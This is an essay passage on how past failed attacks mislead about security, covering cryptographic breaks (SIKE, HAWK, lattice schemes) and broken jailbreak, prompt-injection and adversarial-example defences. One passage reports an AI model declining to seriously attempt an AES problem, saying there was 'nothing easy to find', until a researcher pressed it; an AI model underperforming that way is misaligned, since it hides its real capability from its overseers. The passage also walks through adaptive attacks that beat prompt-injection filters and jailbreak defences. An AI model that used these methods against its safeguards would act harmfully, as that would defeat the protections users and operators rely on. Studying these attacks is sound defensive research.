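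Nobody can measure the failure rate of newly selected schemes until attackers have had time to work on them. If a committee excludes every scheme with a known break, none of its choices has a known break, however many are breakable. Of the 48 schemes still unbroken in January 2019, 25% were broken in less than five years. At a steady pace, that is about 6% of the remaining schemes each year.

In 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study, and only a few weeks later two teams independently published fast attacks on it. One attack recovered a key for the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

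### Two years, then sixty hours

HAWK is a more recent example, from a second NIST competition for digital signatures. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of second-round evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK was one of nine schemes still under consideration. HAWK was fast, had small signatures and needed only whole-number arithmetic. NIST encouraged researchers to keep studying its hardness assumption.

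In late June four researchers published an attack that they conjectured would scale well enough to break HAWK at any practical size. It relied on four unproved assumptions, which they had not yet tested. Saarinen spent about 48 hours implementing it with AI models. In small tests, the crucial step succeeded 17 times in 2,467 tries, and when the size doubled it failed all 51 times. The attack failed because one of the assumptions was wrong, and Saarinen published the result on 5 July.

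On 28 July Anthropic announced a successful attack on HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview had found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
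| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates |

The figures for the two larger versions come from The Hacker News (2026). Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so HAWK-512 remains safe in practice. It would still count as broken under Bernstein's rules, because the attack takes fewer than 2^143 operations. HAWK's designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would then have lost much of its appeal.

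Two years of expert review of HAWK had been weaker evidence of its security than it seemed. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack well. The scheme also relied on a new hardness assumption, so failed attacks on older lattice schemes said little about its security. The designers made this assumption more specific between 2022 and 2025, and the underlying problem became less familiar as the proofs became more rigorous. The attack itself nearly failed, because one worker in Anthropic's team of AI agents rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and a slightly different run might have ended there if a second worker had not persisted with it.

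### Watching the price of the best attack

A count of failed attacks doesn't distinguish a paper that nearly breaks a cipher from one that gets nowhere. Cryptographers can do better because they usually publish how many operations the best attack so far needs, even when that is too many to carry out. For example, suppose two ciphers must each withstand 2^128 operations. Researchers have published 20 attacks on each, and the best needs 2^140. That figure has never changed for the first cipher, but for the second it started at 2^200 and each paper lowered the exponent by three. Both ciphers have the same number of failed attacks and the same margin today, but four more papers like the last 20 would use up the second cipher's margin.

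Attacks on lattice schemes have kept improving, at varying speeds. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional lattice scheme would take about 2^150 operations. According to the cr.yp.to blog, many small improvements have since brought that number far lower, and FrodoKEM's designers responded by using much larger dimensions. Further speedups appeared in October and December 2025. In February 2026, a paper reported saving a few more bits in attacks on ML-KEM by exploiting its particular structure.

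The estimates are uncertain. In 2021 Kyber's designers estimated that attacking its smallest version would take 2^151 gates, eight bits above NIST's minimum, and said that this figure could be off by up to 16 bits in either direction. Bernstein describes a later improvement in attacks that removed almost ten bits. By then NIST had also begun accounting for the large amounts of memory an attack uses, which it thought added something like 20 to 40 bits. Whether Kyber had a comfortable margin therefore depended on how the work was counted, and analysts can track a trend only if they keep counting the same way.

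HAWK's designers had analysed attacks on a 1,024-dimensional lattice for HAWK-512. A result presented at the Eurocrypt conference earlier in 2026 potentially reduced this to 512 dimensions, and Anthropic's attack needs only 257. The computation required grows exponentially with the dimension, so anyone following the human researchers' progress had reason to worry before July, while anyone counting only successful breaks did not.

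For ciphers such as AES, researchers also attack weakened versions. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Anthropic's model made an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2^105 chosen messages and doesn't reach an eighth round. The model made much more progress against LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 rounds required 2^86 operations, and the model's takes under an hour on a desktop computer. From these attacks, users of either cipher can see how many rounds remain as a margin, which they couldn't learn from a record of "not broken".

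The AES work also showed that a record of failed attacks can discourage new attempts. At first the model did not seriously attempt the problem, and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". It looked for new ideas only after a researcher repeatedly encouraged it, and found the important one about three days later. Human experts may also avoid a target that everyone else has failed to break, which would make later years without a successful attack weaker evidence of security than earlier ones.

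Tracking how much computation the best known attack required would not have predicted the break of SIKE. During the first round of the competition, some researchers argued that its designers had underestimated how much computation an attack would take. The amount seemed, if anything, to be rising, until a new method broke SIKE with very little computation. A steady trend shows what attackers are achieving with existing methods, and a safety margin protects against further improvement in those methods, but neither can rule out a completely new approach.

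### The lattice attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal model had found the attack, and an independent panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had examined it before publication. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break their smallest versions, which makes it much less efficient than older attacks.

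The importance of the result lies in how the cost grows. Earlier attacks take exponentially longer as the lattice gets larger. In the new attack, if one measure of the scheme's complexity stays fixed, the time grows roughly as

n^(c × log₂ n)

where *n* is the size of each structured block and *c* is a constant. For very large *n* this is much smaller than any exponential. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *n* = 256, for which the formula gives 2^(64c), so a constant of 16 would already mean 2^1024 operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes.

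The budget (t, q, ε) matters because a hardness assumption can be false for enormous inputs without any consequence for real ones. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm beats trying every possibility only if the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) worked with ChatGPT to turn the result into an attack on structured lattices, but the sizes involved were too large to say where it would overtake existing methods.

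CIRG expects researchers to improve Anthropic's attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they can make it more efficient than existing attacks on real systems. Three days after the announcement, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. The attack gives some support to Bernstein's suspicion that people had not looked hard enough for quantum attacks, though it does not add to his tally.

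Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without special structure. CIRG regarded this as meaningful evidence for schemes built on unstructured lattices, together with new theoretical results in their favour. This inference is reasonable because the same model had just found new results in the field, which served as a rough positive control. But nobody outside the company could estimate how likely the search was to find a better attack if one existed. CIRG urged AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

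Two days later, US security agencies revealed that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Published attacks are therefore only part of the record. The agencies did not identify the systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the details of the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken, in the technical sense. Other experts were more cautious and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

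If Valsorda is right, researchers took too much comfort from about four decades of public failure to find a serious weakness in well-chosen elliptic curves. Even if he is wrong, they can no longer assume that anyone who finds an attack will publish it. As Soghoian understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had halted the companies' cryptography research and proposed a "first look" at any future findings. Both steps would make public silence weaker evidence of security.

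### One lock or two

People who replace elliptic curves with ML-KEM can either drop the old system or keep it as a second layer. If they keep it, an attacker must break both systems to read a message. Browsers and servers already use this combination widely. In June 2026 the body that sets internet standards was voting on whether to publish a specification for ML-KEM alone.

Bernstein wants to keep both layers. In the cr.yp.to blog he compares the second layer to a seatbelt, which adds almost no burden and helps when something unexpected goes wrong. One of his reasons is that, in his survival data, people broke a quarter of the schemes that had survived a first round of attack. Another is that software can have flaws that no study of the mathematics would find. Kyber's reference program has needed three rounds of emergency repairs for such flaws, which leak secrets through the time a computation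 takes.

Bernstein quotes a supporter of using ML-KEM alone, who argued that no known attack exploits its particular structure to do better than general lattice attacks. The supporter also cited the proof about the hardest instances and claimed that older systems have nothing similar. Bernstein answers the first point with the February paper that saved a few bits. The second point is wrong for elliptic curves, which have a short proof. A public key is a point sG, and the attacker wants the secret number *s*. Adding a random multiple rG gives (s + r)G, which is a random instance. Anyone who can solve random instances learns s + r and can subtract *r* to get *s*. A method that works on random keys therefore works on every key, with no need for a larger system.

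The events of December strengthened a different argument for the new standards, which is that the old layer may no longer add much. Valsorda points out that the NSA's rules for classified systems allow only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as general-purpose choices, and that its new advice shows no sign of new concern about either. He also takes some confidence from the AI laboratories' work, because they were evidently studying lattices and the best attack they had found was Anthropic's, which is impractical. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan NIST set out in October for retiring the older systems, and NIST has since urged organisations to move faster. Keeping the old layer means more code to maintain, and it offers no protection from an attacker with a large quantum computer.

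An elliptic-curve layer can be useful alongside ML-KEM even if its security is doubtful. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating a particular installation of ML-KEM, through either the mathematics or the software, and a 50% chance of defeating the elliptic curve. If the two are independent, the attacker has a 5% chance of reading messages protected by both, half the risk of using ML-KEM alone. If elliptic curves turn out to be worthless, the risk is 10%, the same as with ML-KEM alone, unless the extra code introduces problems.

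This is a reason to keep the second layer wherever it adds little overhead, but not to delay the move to ML-KEM to add it. CIRG likewise recommends continuing the transition while combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, choosing the largest practical keys and making each scheme easy to replace. Those precautions are useful even if the next attack is of a kind that past failed attacks gave no reason to expect.

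## Why have machine-learning defences that passed their tests so often been broken?

Researchers who defend machine-learning systems have often published the share of attacks that failed, which has been a poor guide to what the next attacker could do. They have less often published how much work the best attack would take, as cryptographers usually do when they fail to break a cipher.

These researchers worry about adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies), jailbreaks of language models, and *prompt injection*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, to make the model do what the attacker wants.

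### Three surveys of image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, from the first seven papers to propose such methods. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. An attacker who knew exactly how each detector worked evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

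One of these defences caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more alteration to the pictures.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tried to break nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. They broke six completely and one partly. The other two were as strong as their inventors claimed, but the claims were modest. With the better one, the classifier labelled only 47% of attacked images correctly.

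Other researchers responded to the criticism by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then got around all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Under attack, most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate than an undefended one.

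Tramèr and colleagues broke these defences without new techniques. They found that inventors had often tested a new defence with an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. Because the attack was designed for the earlier defence, it was close to a static test of the new one.

### When the defence disables the test

Most attacks on image classifiers use the *gradient*, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score for the correct label. The attacker calculates the gradient, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats both steps hundreds of times.

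Seven of the nine ICLR defences disrupted the slope that attackers follow to find images that fool a classifier, often without their inventors intending it. One converted each pixel's brightness into a coarse code, which turned the smooth slope into a staircase. Each step is flat, so an attack that follows the slope stops there, even though images that fool the classifier still exist. The inventors' own attack left this classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues calculated the slope as if the stairs were a ramp, and accuracy fell to 0%.

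It is as if the maker of the digit-by-digit keypad had muffled its click. A burglar who listens for the click will fail, but the keypad still accepts one digit at a time, so a burglar who finds another way to tell when it has accepted a digit will get in as quickly as before.

A defence can make a test less likely to detect a weakness without making the defence any less likely to be broken. If it completely disables the attack used in the test, the test cannot detect any weakness, so the attack's failure is no evidence of security.

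Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs of a faulty test that can be checked without a second system as a positive control. The test is suspect if an attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step, or if an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who can't. An attacker who may alter a picture without limit should always succeed, because they could replace a cat with a dog, so any failure is the fault of the search.

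Tramèr and colleagues found a further problem in several evaluations. An attack tries to improve a number at each step, but the number these attacks used was a poor measure of success. Even a perfect search could have reached the best possible value without producing a working adversarial example.

Small changes to a test can reverse its result. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler beat Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on every attempt after making only three changes to an attack that the defence's inventors had used to test it.

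### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reported that the field was repeating its earlier mistakes with language models. The researchers tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

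Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder of the user's request. Others trained the model on known attacks, filtered suspicious text, or ran a check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and reads text that an attacker may have planted. The static test tried one fixed attack template in each of 80 cases. The adaptive attack used a language model to write candidate texts, observed what the agent did, and improved the most promising candidates for up to 800 queries. The table shows the share of cases in which each attack succeeded, for two of the models they tested. It omits the eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, because that defence is itself a specially trained model.

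| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

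A defence can pass a static test even if it does nothing. In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed template never worked even on the undefended model, so its failure against a defended version is no evidence that the defence had any effect.

MetaSecAlign's inventors had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also succeeded every time against the twelfth defence, Data Sentinel.

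Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences, because they used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences and aimed to show that the original evaluations were misleading. The agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard switched on, compared with 74% without it, so PIGuard's 71% is less impressive than it may look.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that contestants and the automated search both attempted, the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

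The contest's success rates per submission look far less alarming, but even a low rate can make a break likely over many attempts. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If submissions were independent, 500 of them at 0.4% would have an 87% chance of including at least one success. In the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of six models. A filter that only blocks text should not make an agent easier to fool, so the difference probably comes from who was submitting and what they had already learned. The contest rewarded short attacks, which gave people a reason to keep submitting variations on one that worked.

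A failed automated attack is weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than for an image classifier. With images, an automated search guided by gradients finds adversarial examples far better than a person can. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why this advantage doesn't carry over to language models. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, any text may be an attack, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". They also acknowledge the opposing argument that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler in principle, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour, while a classifier must get every label right.

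Two 2026 studies found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time on a small model against defences that do best in static tests, including PIGuard and MELON. *AutoDojo* found that adaptive attacks succeeded at substantial rates against most defences that had stopped the static attack. In a few comparisons, mostly against weak defences, its adaptive attack did worse than the static one. A tester can avoid underestimating the danger by running both attacks and counting a test case as broken if either succeeds, much as Athalye and colleagues recommended for images.

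### More attempts, or better ones?

Nasr and colleagues made one attempt per case in their static test and up to 800 in their adaptive attack, so some of the gap between the static and adaptive results may come from the number of attempts rather than from adapting the attack to the defence.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) held the scenarios and models fixed and varied the number of rounds. In each of 21 scenarios, one AI model tried to manipulate another, for example into revealing a password or accepting a paper that it should reject. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Each model defended in 315 campaigns.

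| Defender | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the campaigns stopped at 15 rounds, so the last column is not a ceiling.

These figures show the danger of testing only one round, but they don't show that attackers learned anything. If every attempt against Claude had an independent 0.55% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 7.9% of campaigns. There would also be about a one-in-six chance of no first-round successes across all 315 campaigns, so that outcome would not be surprising.

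A second experiment separates the effect of learning from that of persistence. Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers the same limit of 15 attempts on three scenarios, but only one group could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them. Attackers with that history won 13 of 36 campaigns, and attackers without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a large difference of 11 wins to none.

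Defenders can benefit from memory too. In another experiment, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 campaigns against defenders with no memory of earlier rounds, and in 17 of 54 against defenders that had it.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of attacks. A sequence beat the same model again 67% of the time, but beat a different model only 12% of the time. This helps to explain why static tests are so easy to pass, since most attacks that worked on last year's models are likely to fail on a different model.

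Learning doesn't always help. Google DeepMind tested *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave an attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had evaded the probe and obtained a harmful answer. They ran this 20 times for each of 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they calculated what would happen if the attacker forgot everything and simply repeated its first turn. If *M* of the *N* first turns succeed, the chance of at least one success in *T* independent tries is

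1 − (1 − M/N)^T

On average across the requests, repetition did better than the adaptive procedure for every number of turns above one. When the attacker could see successes and failures from other runs, the adaptive procedure did better, but by a negligible margin.

The two studies are consistent if learning from failed attempts matters most when blind attempts rarely work. Kramár and colleagues' attacker succeeded on about 20% of first turns, so it could do well by trying again. Jain and colleagues' attackers almost never succeeded immediately, so they had to find out why their attempts failed. A system with a long clean record is more like the second case, provided that capable attackers have tried to break it.

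Kramár and colleagues' result also concerns only one way of adapting, which may have been a poor one. They used an automated optimiser to improve the attacker's instructions between campaigns, and the success rate of a single turn rose from 20% to 26%. They don't present their finding as good news for defenders either, since they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

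### What budget should the attacker have?

Athalye and colleagues rejected the objection that no real attacker has unlimited time, money and knowledge of the defence. If finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they wrote, the second is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues also assume a large computing budget, and do not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. They do accept security that depends on an attack needing more computing power than any attacker could have, as in cryptography.

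Inventors have also been bad at judging which attacks would take too much computation. One of the ICLR defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its inventors dismissed a stronger attack, which averaged over many of these random changes, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a defence that makes attacks expensive enough may be as useful as one that makes them fail, because real attackers have finite budgets and want a return on them. It proposes plotting the share of attacks that succeed against the computation used, and finding how much computation is needed for that share to reach 50%. This is close to Littlewood and colleagues' security function, with computing operations as the unit of effort.

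They measured this in trillions of operations per harmful request, for three existing kinds of jailbreak on two models of different sizes from the same family.

| Attack | Smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient | 20 | 400 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another AI model | 15.5 | 39 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8 | 23 | 2.8 times |

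A tester who used only the gradient attack would conclude that the larger model was 20 times harder to break than the smaller one. An attacker who could choose any method would use templates, and would need less than three times as much effort as for the smaller model. The gradient attacks were also quick, taking between three and ten hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. When attacks are this quick, Athalye and colleagues' impatience seems justified.

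A defender can legitimately claim security against attackers with a limited budget, as cryptographers often do, if the defender states the budget and justifies it. "No attack we tried succeeded within 50 queries" is a precise statement that others can check, and it may be useful to a service that closes an account after 50 suspicious requests. In Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. A limit on queries would therefore have stopped some of these attacks, as long as the attacker couldn't open new accounts or practise on another copy of the model.

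Such tests can't support the brochure's claim that breaking in costs *at least* a certain amount. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the cost of three known attacks, and the cheapest sets only an upper limit on the cost of a break, because someone may find a cheaper one. Their unit also leaves out human ingenuity, which was decisive in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

### Are the broken defences typical?

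The three surveys and Nasr and colleagues examined 44 defences in total and beat 42, at least in part. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of theirs, but they did not choose those twelve at random. If they had, the result would put the share of breakable defences above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound.

Athalye and colleagues' sample is the hardest to dismiss, because they took every defence of a certain kind from one conference. They broke seven of the nine, which is compatible with a true break rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, but they settled on the thirteen beforehand and reported all the results. They also chose only papers that leading conferences had accepted, which should have favoured the defences if reviewers can recognise good ones.

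Other choices made the record look worse for defences in general. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical guarantees. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Nasr and colleagues add that such systems suit only some tasks. *AutoDojo* found injections that beat some system-level defences, more often when the defence relied on a model's judgement while running. Researchers who fail to break a defence may also never publish, and nobody knows how often this happens.

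Some defences have lasted. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacks generated during the training process, and certificates based on random sampling. Adversarial training, however, makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect it against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, and the certificates usually cover only changes too small for a person to see.

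The strongest bias may come from how defences get published. Inventors drop an idea if their own attack breaks it, so the literature consists of defences that passed their inventors' tests. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, of which 10 are sound and 90 breakable. If their tests catch half of the breakable ones, they publish 55 defences, 82% of them breakable. If their tests caught 95% of the breakable ones, they would publish only 14 or 15 defences from the same 100 ideas, about 31% of them breakable.

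## When can a finite sample bound what an adaptive attacker will achieve?

A few of the machine-learning defences that have lasted do not depend on how well anyone attacked them. One kind, certificates based on random sampling, uses a fixed number of trials to bound what any attacker within the threat model can achieve, even with a method nobody has thought of. This works only if the defender controls the randomness and a theorem connects the sample to the worst case.

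Choosing a secret at random can limit even an adaptive attacker. Suppose a keypad checks only complete codes, and its maker drew the six-digit code at random. A burglar who tries 50 different codes has a 50-in-a-million chance of opening the door, however cleverly they choose them.

### Noise that the defender draws

*Randomised smoothing* makes an image classifier harder to fool by adding noise to its input. Earlier researchers had proposed it with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible without further knowledge of the classifier. The method has three steps:

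1. Take any classifier, even one that is easy to fool.
2. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Classify all the copies and answer with the most common label.

An attacker can alter the picture before it arrives, but the defender then adds noise much larger than the alteration. The noisy copies look almost the same as they would have without the attack, so the vote hardly changes.

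To make "hardly" precise, let *d* be the size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of the original picture "cat". The worst classifier with this *p* is one whose mistakes all lie as far as possible in the direction the attacker moves. Even for that classifier, the probability of "cat" after the alteration is

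Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. "Cat" wins the vote as long as this probability is above one half, so no alteration smaller than the following radius can change the answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

A test on clean inputs bounds an attacker's success only if something links the testers' distribution to the attacker's. Here the defender adds the same kind of noise to the clean picture and the attacker's, so the two distributions are bell curves with the same shape and centers a distance *d* apart. The theorem bounds how much more often the classifier can fail on one than on the other.

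### How far clean samples reach

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the picture to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often that label appears. From that count they calculate a lower limit on *p* that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001. They certify the radius only if the limit is above one half.

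In the best case, all *n* copies get the same label. The lower limit on *p* is then α^(1/n), by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on *p* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.3σ |

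If 1,000 noisy copies of the unaltered picture all get the same label, the defender can conclude that at most 0.7% of such copies would get another label. An attacker who alters the picture by 1σ can raise that share to at most 7%, and one who alters it by 2σ can raise it to at most 32%. To change the majority label, the attacker must reach 50%, which takes an alteration of at least 2.5σ. These limits apply to every alteration of a given size, regardless of how the attacker found it or how many they tried.

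Using a hundred times as many copies raises the radius only from 2.5σ to 3.8σ. Adding more noise also raises it, but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of pictures against alterations up to size 0.5, using a classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. Against alterations up to size 3, they could certify at most 12%, using a classifier that labelled only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly.

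### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small as measured by *d*. Turning a photograph by a few degrees can change its pixels by much more than the radius, although a person hardly notices. Researchers have since extended smoothing to some rotations and to other measures of size, but each extension needs a defined set of changes.

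The noise must also be unpredictable. If attackers knew which noise the defender would add, they could choose an alteration that fools the classifier on the resulting noisy copies. They can also aim for a near tie in the vote, so that a system that abstains when votes are close gives no answer.

*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that a certificate with even a 0.1% chance of error is unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance takes far more samples. In the best case, though, reducing the chance of error, α, from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many clean copies. The number of copies needed in the first place is a more serious problem, since certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

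Later work has reduced some of these drawbacks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works with large networks of any design. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and certifies images almost ten times faster. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, and it works for networks with billions of parameters.

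Language models are harder to certify because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, nobody can add Gaussian noise to a word. A defence called SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its formal certificate, the first against jailbreaks, assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed.

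*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. The paper derives a new certificate from this decline, which it measured on two known kinds of attack. The certificate is more realistic, but an attacker may invent a jailbreak that is less affected by character changes than those two were. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences for language models more generally. It also reports that its own defence works against adaptive attacks, but this is ordinary test evidence and not part of a guarantee.

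### An estimate of a bound

A sample can appear to support a guarantee that it doesn't. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a robustness score that starts from a valid theorem. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 2 points higher for "cat" than for "dog", and near that picture the gap can't shrink by more than 10 points per unit of alteration. An attacker then needs an alteration of at least 0.2 (2/10) to change the label from "cat" to "dog".

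The theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere near the picture, which nobody can calculate for a large network. CLEVER measures the slope at random points, keeps the steepest from each batch, and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the overall maximum from these. Engineers use the same methods to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. The main attraction of CLEVER's score was that it doesn't depend on any particular attack.

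A finite sample may miss the places where the slope is steepest. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) imagined an easily fooled classifier that first rounds each pixel. Rounding creates the same kind of staircase as the coarse code in one of the ICLR defences. Almost every random point lands on a flat step, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the classifier as highly robust.

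CLEVER's theorem does not apply to sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The theorem then applies, but the sample can still miss the ramps. If they take up a billionth of the space around the picture, 100,000 random points have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a ramp. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

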